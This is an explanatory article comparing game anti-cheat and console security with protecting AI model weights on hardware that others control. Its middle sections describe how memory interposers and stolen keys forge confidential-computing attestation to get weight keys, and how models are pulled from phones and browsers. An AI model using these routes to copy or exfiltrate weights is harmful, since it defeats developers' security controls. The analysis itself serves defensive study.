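Activision has tried to shut down these sellers as well as ban their customers. It says it has disrupted more than 375 resellers, sent more than 80 legal demands and helped to close 31 main vendors. A seller called Elocarry paused its sales of Call of Duty cheats in August 2026, after Activision had a legal demand delivered to an alleged cheat maker's home in Ohio. TechSpot reported that the pause was temporary.

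Earlier lawsuits had mixed results. South Korea and China have laws against cheat software, but selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, so game companies have mostly sued for copyright infringement. The cheat seller Bossland closed after a US court awarded Blizzard $8 million. Bungie, which makes Destiny 2, won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats, but Collins and colleagues found the site still selling cheats in 2024. Notebookcheck reports that Activision won more than $14 million from EngineOwning in 2024.

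### What each route costs

The prices below come from different years and cover different things. Cheat subscribers pay repeatedly, while a memory-reading card is bought once and can last until an anti-cheat company learns to block it. Koskinas prices such hardware at $6,000, which would pay for almost 15 years of an average subscription.

Bans add to the cost of cheating. Someone who pays $34 a month for a cheat and has to replace a $2 account and a $5 security chip every week would spend about $770 a year. Activision says some cheaters spend more than $1,000 a year on cheats, spare accounts and tools for evading bans.

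Koskinas does not give a price for a pixelbot. A cheater who already pays for a coding agent can have it write a simple one for little extra, and a basic microcontroller board usually costs less than $30. Pixelbots may therefore be the cheapest kind of cheat as well as the kind that protecting the PC does least to stop.

| What the cheater or developer buys | Published price | Source |
|---|---|---|
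| Software cheat, one month | $10 to $240 | Collins and colleagues |
| Common wallhack or aimbot, one month | $34 on average | SecurityBrief UK |
| Call of Duty cheat package, three months | Up to $108 | TechSpot |
| Certificate for signing a cheat's driver, one year | About $600 | Koskinas |
| Bootkit | $300 | Koskinas |
| Memory-reading hardware | $6,000 | Koskinas |
| Pixelbot | None published | |
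| Replacement League of Legends account | About $2 in 2024 | mirageofpenguins |
| Replacement for a banned separate TPM | $5 | Koskinas |

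## Hardware designed to resist its owner, from consoles to AI accelerators

A console maker chooses every part of its machine and can design it from the start to resist attacks by the buyer, whereas gaming PCs were not designed to hide data from their buyers. AI developers who run models on other people's servers now rely on chips with some of the protections found in consoles.

### The Xbox One's $600 target

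Console makers often sell a machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back from games, so piracy can ruin them. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) gives this as Microsoft's main reason for treating the Xbox One's owner as a threat. The article summarises a talk by Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security at Microsoft.

Microsoft's earlier consoles had not resisted their owners for long. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes how Andrew Huang recovered the secret start-up code of the first Xbox, released in 2001, by tapping an unencrypted connection between its chips. In 2011 hackers used cheap hardware to defeat the start-up checks of the next console, the Xbox 360, and Microsoft could fix the problem only in newly built machines.

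Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, on the assumption that its owner could tap or replace anything outside the main processor. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) includes even the console's memory among the parts whose data Microsoft could not trust. Microsoft did trust the processor, which it designed with AMD, because altering circuits made with a 28-nanometre process would cost an owner far too much.

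The keys therefore stay inside the processor. A small security processor on the same chip checks each stage of the start-up and makes each key available only during the stage that needs it. When the owner starts a game, the processor decrypts it, then encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in memory, so anyone who taps the memory gets only encrypted data. The console also blocks downgrades to older system software, so an owner can't bring back a flaw that Microsoft has fixed, the way BlackLotus did on PCs by using old boot files.

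Microsoft wanted an attack on the console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that a would-be pirate would do better to buy the games. It did not try to make the console impossible to break. 3mdeb also recounts that a group bought several consoles, stripped the processor down layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. Microsoft had accepted that risk because the tools for such work cost thousands of dollars.

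### Twelve years of resistance

In 2019 Chen said that nobody had broken the Xbox One to pirate games or cheat in nearly six years. According to Prado, researchers published an attack in 2024 on the kernel of SystemOS, one part of the system software. It affected both the Xbox One and its successor. The hardware protections lasted until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the boot ROM, the first code the processor runs.

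Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls Gaasedelen's attack the first compromise of the console's boot ROM in about 12 years. He disturbed the hardware so that it skipped some of its protections. He could then run his own code before the console checked any signatures, decrypt every later stage of the system software and take control of the machine. The boot ROM is permanently built into the chip, so Microsoft can't repair the early consoles that have the flaw.

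*Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of Gaasedelen's talk, explains why he targeted the boot ROM. Microsoft had protected the other layers separately and tied them to changing keys, so breaking one version of the software did not unlock the next. Only the boot ROM lacked this protection. Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments to study it, and finding reliable settings for the attack took millions of attempts.

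The attack came more than five years after Microsoft released the Xbox One's successor. By then Microsoft had presumably sold most of the games it would ever sell for the older console, so the design had served its commercial purpose. The console's online services probably also discouraged modification. Prado points out that console makers shut modified machines out of online play, which many owners value more than the modification.

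Microsoft has since brought the approach to PCs with Pluton, a security processor inside the main processor that can act as the PC's TPM (Microsoft, 2020). An attacker can tap the connection between a separate TPM and the main processor, and Pluton removes that connection. Microsoft said nobody could extract Pluton's keys, even with complete physical possession of the PC. Gaasedelen's attack on early Xbox One chips doesn't disprove that claim, but Microsoft had presented the Xbox One as the design's first success.

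### Releasing a model's key to a server

An AI developer has a similar problem when its model runs on somebody else's server. The operator of an ordinary server can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model anywhere. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that weights travel unencrypted between the main processor's memory and the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations. Someone with access to the hardware could intercept them with a device on the PCIe connection. The weights also sit in large continuous blocks of memory, which makes them easier to find than a few players' positions in a game.

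Confidential computing is the chip industry's answer. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, so the hypervisor can't read that memory the way a cheat hypervisor reads a game's. Nvidia has a matching mode for its GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works with TDX on a server. The processor and the GPU each produce signed evidence of their state, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after that evidence passes verification.

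A developer can build on this to send a model to an operator it does not trust. Details vary, but the exchange works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the operator the encrypted file. The key stays on the developer's own key server.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine with software that the developer has approved. The processor records a hash of that software.
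3. The virtual machine gets a signed report from the GPU and checks that the GPU is genuine and has its confidential mode on. The two then set up an encrypted connection.
4. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key server for a nonce. The processor signs a quote that contains the nonce, the software's hash and a hash of the new public key.
5. The key server checks the quote and the GPU's report against the manufacturers' certificates, and compares the software's hash with the approved one.
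6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Nobody else has the private key, so only that virtual machine can recover the weights' key.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

If the design works, an operator who goes looking for the weights finds the following:

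| Place | What the operator can get |
|---|---|
| Disk | The developer's encrypted file |
| Main memory | Data encrypted with a key held by the processor |
| PCIe connection to the GPU | Encrypted traffic |
| GPU memory | Nothing, because the GPU refuses access from outside the protected virtual machine |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | Encrypted traffic |

The approved software also has to be secure, because the key server will release the key to it even if it has a bug that lets a user write the weights to an ordinary disk.

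The operator keeps control of almost everything else. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about AI models, assumes an attacker who runs the hypervisor and can tamper with the disks, the other virtual machines and any device outside the protected area. Such an operator can refuse to start the model, cut its network connection or turn it off, and can see when it is busy and how much data goes in and out. *PAL*M* excludes physical attacks from its threat model, including tapping the memory connections and swapping GPUs.

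### Boards between the processor and its memory

Researchers carried out such attacks on real servers in 2025 using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker also needs control of the server's main software, which the server's operator already has.

The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Both defeated Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, and Battering RAM also defeated AMD's SEV-SNP. The equipment cost under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap (Keysight, 2025).

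TEE.fail followed within weeks and worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *Poster* that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

In September 2026 another team, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, published *DDRop*, whose interposer can also interfere with what the memory stores. They list $159 of parts, not counting labour or development, and they released the designs, so others can avoid much of the development cost.

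| Attack | Memory | Products affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | False attestation that looked genuine |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
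| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | On TDX, a virtual machine's memory and false attestation |

None of these teams had to break the encryption algorithm. The weakness is in how server processors use it. Each block of memory depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the processor encrypts the same data and writes it to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values and sometimes deduce secrets from them. The processor also has no way to check that the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version, because if an attacker keeps an old version in memory, it still decrypts correctly.

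Intel's earlier SGX for ordinary PCs did better. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an input to its encryption changed with every write. In simplified form:

ciphertext = E(key, address, write number, data)

The same data now looks different each time it is written. But the processor has to keep track of the write numbers and stop anyone from resetting them to earlier values, which becomes harder as the memory grows. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection to raise the memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI servers need that capacity because the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

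### What the attacks did to attestation

For a model's owner, losing trustworthy attestation is worse than a leak from one server's memory. TEE.fail extracted a key that Intel's system uses to authenticate a server's attestation reports. The server was fully up to date, and Intel's checks still classed it as trusted. The stolen key made it possible to sign any report on any computer.

Suppose a dishonest customer has such a key and asks a developer for a model. The customer creates the pair of keys in step 4 on an ordinary computer and signs a false quote that attributes the pair to an approved virtual machine. The signature and nonce are valid and the hash is the one the developer expects, so the key server sends the key to the weights. The customer can then decrypt the weights on an unprotected machine.

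The GPU's report should be an additional obstacle, because Nvidia's chip signs it with its own key. But Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were theirs. Meanwhile, they ran the work, including a program for using a language model, without protection. The check confirmed that a genuine GPU had signed the report, but not that the same GPU was doing the work.

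DDRop produces false attestation without a stolen key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine with software of their choice, then replaced its recorded hash with that of a trusted virtual machine. The processor signed the false record. The researchers also read the memory of another customer's virtual machine and left it running with no sign of tampering.

TDX has an optional, stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the team read the other machine's memory only in the default mode, but the false attestation worked in both. The stronger mode could therefore protect a model already running in somebody else's virtual machine, but would not stop an operator from obtaining the key for a new copy.

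Operators may not need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. As the title implies, a processor could then appear to have the latest security updates without being secure. *Mior* (September 2026) presented another software attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor could read protected memory or forge attestation. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted AI model weights from information leaked by encrypted memory.

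AMD gave a CVE number to *SKYFALL*, another attack that leaks data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. Chip makers can fix some flaws of this kind with updates, and a developer can then withhold keys from processors without the update. But if a processor's root secret has leaked, an attacker can forge proof that it has any update, so the developer would have to stop trusting that whole generation of processors or find another way to identify uncompromised machines.

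Garrett objected to Epic's plan for Linux because a genuine chip may be attesting to a different machine. Data centres have a similar problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into the encrypted connections that carry attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and in every case an attacker could get a client to verify a legitimate server and then send its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

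### "Out of scope"

In a security notice replying to the researchers, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but said that physical attacks of this type remained out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position, and they advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

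The makers have a reasonable case. Large cloud companies guard their buildings, and an intruder would have to reach the right server, install the board and take over the server's software. *TEE Anchor* also describes tightly guarded data centres as more resistant to these attacks. A cloud company also risks its whole business if customers catch it tampering with their machines.

But the makers sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, and the provider employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that an attacker could install their board in minutes and do everything else through software. They say the opportunity could come from rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or governments that compel a provider to give them access. If customers must trust the provider to prevent all of these, the chip protects them mainly from other customers and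 remote intruders, which is useful but much less than the makers promised.

A proper fix requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. In November 2026, AMD announced chips with more physical protection. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* identifies them as a version of Versal, a family of chips for embedded systems, and Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that they have protection on the back of the silicon. That could make the chip itself harder to attack, but it does not change the memory encryption of AMD's EPYC server processors, which run SEV-SNP.

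### Models on customers' premises

For now, some services have started to check where a server is as well as what it runs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre. A stricter service can keep a list of individual processors in secure buildings and refuse to send secrets to any others. Like the employer's record of laptops in Garrett's example, this would stop a customer from using a stolen attestation key at home, unless the key belonged to a listed processor.

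Chuang and colleagues found that such checks were needed because several blockchain services let anybody join with a server that passed attestation, wherever it was. One of them, BuilderNet, processed transactions worth millions of dollars a month, and a dishonest operator could have used the attack to extract its secrets and trade on them. The services relied on the chips because they did not want to trust the operators, but the chip makers assume in their threat model that operators keep the hardware physically safe.

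AI developers face the same mismatch when they install a model in a customer's building. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models this way through Google Distributed Cloud, on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing. Nvidia said this would keep customers' prompts private and protect the model from unauthorised access and tampering. Many customers for such a service are banks, governments and other organisations that can't send their data to an outside cloud.

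Most of those customers have little reason to steal a model and a lot to lose in a lawsuit. But a dishonest customer, or an employee with access to the server room, would have plenty of time and nobody watching, just as a console's owner does. Confirming the server's location would not help the developer much, because the server would be where it was supposed to be. The developer would need someone other than the customer to guard it, or at least seals and cameras that the customer could not tamper with undetected.

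## Why copying a model is harder to stop than cheating in a game

A customer with a model in their server room controls the machine it runs on, as does a cheater playing a game at home. But a cheat has to stay undetected match after match while connected to the game company's server, whereas someone copying a model needs to read its weights only once. They can do that with the network cable unplugged, then run the copy on a computer the developer doesn't know about.

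Many anti-cheat measures work because cheaters keep coming back to the game. If Vanguard misses a cheat on Monday, Riot can update Vanguard on Tuesday and catch the same player on Wednesday. A model's developer can also improve its protection, but can't recall a copy that somebody has already made. Banning the customer achieves little either, because the copy runs without the developer's server.

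A stolen model may also stay useful for months or years, while an opponent's position in a game is out of date within seconds. A wallhack therefore has to keep reading memory for as long as its user plays, which gives the anti-cheat many chances to notice it. *CloakLM* points out that AI services use the same saved weights for millions of requests, and that a competitor with a stolen copy could run or adapt it at almost no extra cost.

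Someone copying a model can also recover from mistakes. If the machine crashes halfway through, they can restart it and try again, whereas a player whose cheat crashes the game may lose the match.

### Two illustrations

Suppose a company installs its software on 100,000 machines, and each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating the protection. Both numbers are invented. If the software is a game, the company can expect 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 cheaters. That would be excellent, since Riot's figures imply about 70 per 100,000 player slots.

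If the software contains a secret model, the developer cares about whether anyone succeeds at all. With N machines and a chance p on each, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

The same protection that nearly eliminates cheating almost guarantees that somebody copies the model. The result depends heavily on the number of machines:

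| Machines | Chance of a copy if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a copy if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk of the model being copied at 1% across 100,000 machines, the developer would need protection that fails on only one machine in 10 million. Some models go to far more than 100,000 machines. Google says in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* that its software for running models on users' hardware reaches hundreds of millions of devices.

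The formula assumes that attacks on different machines succeed or fail independently, which is unrealistic. At the opposite extreme, either every owner succeeds or none does, so the chance that anyone copies the model is only 1 in 10,000, although the average number of successful attacks is still 10. Real machines fall between these extremes, because they share flaws but their owners differ in skill and determination.

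Copying a model's weights could also take little time. An early memory-reading card for PCILeech could copy 150 megabytes a second. At that speed, 8 gigabytes of weights, enough for a small language model, would take 53 seconds (8,000 ÷ 150). A terabyte, enough for a very large model, would take just under two hours. These figures illustrate only the transfer time. That card could reach only the first 4 gigabytes of a PC's memory, and a terabyte of weights would normally be spread across many GPUs.

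### Models recovered from browsers and phones

Often the owner needs no special hardware, because they can copy an unencrypted file. Google's Chrome browser can download a small language model called Gemini Nano and run it on the user's PC. In 2024 someone posted the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the heading *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. The post named the folder where Chrome kept the weights and explained how to run them outside Chrome's own features. The file in another upload, *gemini-nano* by wave-on-discord, was 1.78 gigabytes. By May 2026 Chrome was storing a 4-gigabyte file called weights.bin on some users' computers, according to beSpacific's *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026).

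Phones hold models too. SafetyCore, a Google service for Android, looks for nudity in pictures and blurs them without sending them to a server. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the service's model among the files it had downloaded to a Pixel 6 phone. They recognised it by a short label that the model's file format puts near the start of every file.

Google had quantised the model, which means storing each weight as a small whole number to save space. This doesn't hide the weights, because the file also contains the two numbers needed to reverse the process approximately:

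w ≈ s × (q − z)

Here q is the stored whole number, s is a scale and z is the value that represents zero. The researchers used the restored weights to calculate small changes to a picture that would make the model misjudge it. A copy can therefore do harm even if nobody wants to use the model for its original purpose, because an attacker can test altered pictures on it in private, then send one to somebody else's phone.

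Defences against misleading a model with altered input seem to lag behind. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues reviewed 71 research works in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) and found that roughly a third of the attack papers were about this method, but none of the defence papers addressed it. About half of the proposed defences dealt with the theft of intellectual property.

Encrypting SafetyCore's file would have made the model harder to find, but the phone must decrypt a model before an ordinary processor can use it. Guyomard and colleagues explain that somebody with full control of the phone can capture the model as it loads. An older study by Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models did not protect them. The researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did. Together, those figures mean that models could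 be extracted from about 80% of the apps.

Apple's devices also contain many readable models. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and related pieces of data from system software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. They found unencrypted weights in 368 of them. They also converted 155 compiled models, which standard desktop tools could not open, into a form those tools could load and run. These totals include copies of the same model from different devices. Many of the models do narrow jobs, such as sorting text messages or predicting when a battery will finish charging, so Apple may not have thought them worth hiding.

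Apple seems to have protected its on-device language model better. RSAC, which runs a large security conference, estimated that people owned at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence by December 2025. Its researchers bypassed some of the system's defences, but as far as they could tell, users and apps could not directly read the language model's unencrypted weights. However, an owner who dismantles the device or breaks into its operating system has more options than an ordinary user or app.

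These cases all involve models small enough to run on a phone or PC. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. The report presumably does not count it as theft when people copy files a company sent them. Leading developers mostly keep their best models on servers they own or rent, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen if they shipped those models to customers.

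### Who would copy a model, and why

Few people can defeat good protection, and many of those who could have no reason to try. The shortage of capable attackers does less to protect models than games. A cheat developer can sell an attack to thousands of unskilled customers, but each customer has to run it on their own machine and risk a ban. If one expert copies a model and publishes it, anyone can download the file without attacking anything.

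Customers' low motivation to copy a model protects a developer more when the developer chooses its customers. With 20 installations and a 1 in 10,000 chance of copying at each, the risk of at least one copy is 0.2%. That risk rises to 18% if the chance is 1 in 100 for each customer, so the developer needs to choose carefully.

Contracts and audits should also discourage business customers from leaking a model, since they have money to lose in court, but may not stop an individual employee. After a model called Miqu appeared online in January 2024, VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a quantised version of an older Mistral model, but according to The Decoder it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark.

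Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in the leaked version. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes a way to add watermarks to models already on people's devices. A watermark can help a developer prove where a model came from, and fear of being identified may deter a customer's employee from leaking it. But a watermark would do little to deter an anonymous thief in a country where the developer can't sue.

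Hardware costs limit who can use a copied model, but only if the model is large. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The GPU costs less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would fill 32 of them, at a cost of up to $80,000, not including the computers to hold them. Few hobbyists would pay that, but a company or government could buy or rent the hardware.

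Delaying a thief is a better reason to protect a model, even if the protection will eventually fail. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If protection lasts longer than that, a thief might do just as well to download a free model. Microsoft benefited from a similar delay with the Xbox One.

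The average doesn't apply to every model, though. A bank's model trained on private records may have no free equivalent even after four years. Hardware also lasts longer than the models it runs. Once researchers have worked out how to extract keys from a server processor, a thief can use the same method on each new model the day it arrives. The processor's protection then does little to delay theft until customers replace their servers.

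### Lessons from games and copy protection

Security writers have long connected these problems. When hackers reported extracting secret keys from Sony's PlayStation 5, Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, recalled a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about giving people devices that contain secrets they must not learn. The paper was about smart cards, but he thought its lessons applied equally to the console. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that game platforms counter aimbots with techniques very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts copying of films and music. Cloud platforms use similar techniques to protect their users' data.

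*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 GPU a form of DRM for AI models. Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, argues that protecting weights will become less important over time. He compares it to failed attempts to control Unix source code, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films. The film comparison fits a model on millions of phones quite well, but it fits a model in a few guarded data centres less well, because studios had to sell the public copies of the films they wanted to protect.

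The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws a more hopeful lesson from games. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes building controls into AI chips to enforce export rules, and cites games' use of TPMs against cheating as evidence that the technology already exists, an example CNAS repeated in December 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* also notes that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

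Games are a better precedent for controls on chips than for keeping model weights secret. Under one proposed control, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. An owner who wanted to evade this would have to keep doing so for as long as they used the chip, and regulators who caught them could refuse to renew the licence, much as a game company can ban a cheater. A thief who has copied a model's weights can keep using them without renewing a licence.

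### The developer's choices

A developer can avoid shipping its best model or try to hide the weights from the machine's owner. Each choice reveals something:

| Choice | What the owner or user can learn | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model on a server | Its answers, and what they can imitate from them | Users need a connection and must send their data away |
| Ship a weaker model | Everything about the weaker model | Worse answers |
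| Split the computation | Scrambled weights and the data the GPU handles | Extra work, and weak scrambling so far |
| Ship encrypted weights to attested hardware | Answers, timing and the amount of data, unless the hardware fails | Customers need suitable hardware, and the developer must trust its makers |

A developer that keeps its model on a server can see every request, limit how many each customer makes and close suspicious accounts, much as a game company can. But a customer can still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as one of several methods of extraction. Moving the model to a phone doesn't prevent it. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) found that a slower device allows fewer questions and gives less precise answers, but that an imitating model could still learn a good deal from the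 answers to well-chosen questions.

The developer must also protect the server from intruders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for defending models against the most capable attackers, would keep weights on isolated networks, each inside a single building, and limit how much data can leave. If the limit were one megabyte a second, for example, sending out a terabyte would take more than 11 days, compared with two hours through the memory-reading card. Defenders would have much longer to notice the theft, but they would lose that advantage if a customer had the server.

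**Shipping a weaker model** limits the loss from copying but doesn't prevent it. The developer can keep its better models on servers for harder questions. According to Google's model card for *Gemma 4*, supported Android phones offer this model under the name Gemini Nano. Gemma 4's weights are already public, so nobody gains anything by copying them from a phone.

**Splitting the computation** relies on a small protected area inside the device's processor. This area is too slow to run a large language model, so it sends the heavy multiplication to the GPU. The owner can read the GPU's memory, so the protected area scrambles the weights first and corrects the result afterwards:

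XW = R(X × O(W))

A model multiplies its input by a grid of weights. To hide the weights, designers can scramble them and have a protected area of the machine correct the result. Adding a random number to every weight would hide them well, but the protected area would then have to calculate how much the random numbers had changed the result, which takes as much work as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use simpler changes, such as reordering the grid's columns and multiplying each one by a secret number.

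Suppose the grid has two columns, (3, 4) and (1, 2). The protected area multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (5, 10) and (6, 8). If the input is (1, 1), the GPU adds up each column and returns 15 and 14. The protected area divides these by 5 and 2 and swaps them back, giving 7 and 3, the correct answer.

The owner doesn't know the secret numbers but can see that one column has the proportions 1 to 2 and the other 3 to 4. Many private models are adapted versions of public ones. If the public model has columns with nearly the same proportions, the owner can match the columns and begin to undo the scrambling.

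*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several published schemes had this weakness, including some that also add forms of random noise that take little compute. The attack compares several scrambled versions of the weights with the public model, then trains the result on a small number of the private model's answers, and it produced close imitations of the protected models. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) separately broke ArrowCloak, one of the same schemes.

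Zhou and colleagues also designed stronger scrambling, which on average reduced the imitation's accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new scheme, and they do not claim it is secure against every attack. Most earlier schemes also looked secure until someone designed an attack for them.

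Shipping encrypted weights to attested hardware lets a customer run a strong model without ordinary access to its weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents this as protection against attackers who have broken into a server. But a customer who owns the server doesn't have to break in, and can try the cheap circuit boards that have already been used to defeat attestation on current processors.

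Smaller devices have similar gaps. *Tessera* (2026) describes a way to decrypt weights as they stream into an AI chip on a phone or similar device. The design does not protect against attackers who measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that GPUs in such devices leak weights through a similar physical side channel. *Tessera*'s encryption also can't detect altered weights, so an attacker who can't read them might still damage the model.

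AI security experts want better hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, and a tamper-proof module specifically for model weights eighth.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two ways to tie a model more closely to its chip. One uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights work only on one chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors, leaving no separate file to copy. An owner might still take the chip apart, as one group did with the Xbox One's processor, and try to read the weights. The developer also couldn't replace the model without replacing the chip, which is a serious drawback because models become outdated so quickly.
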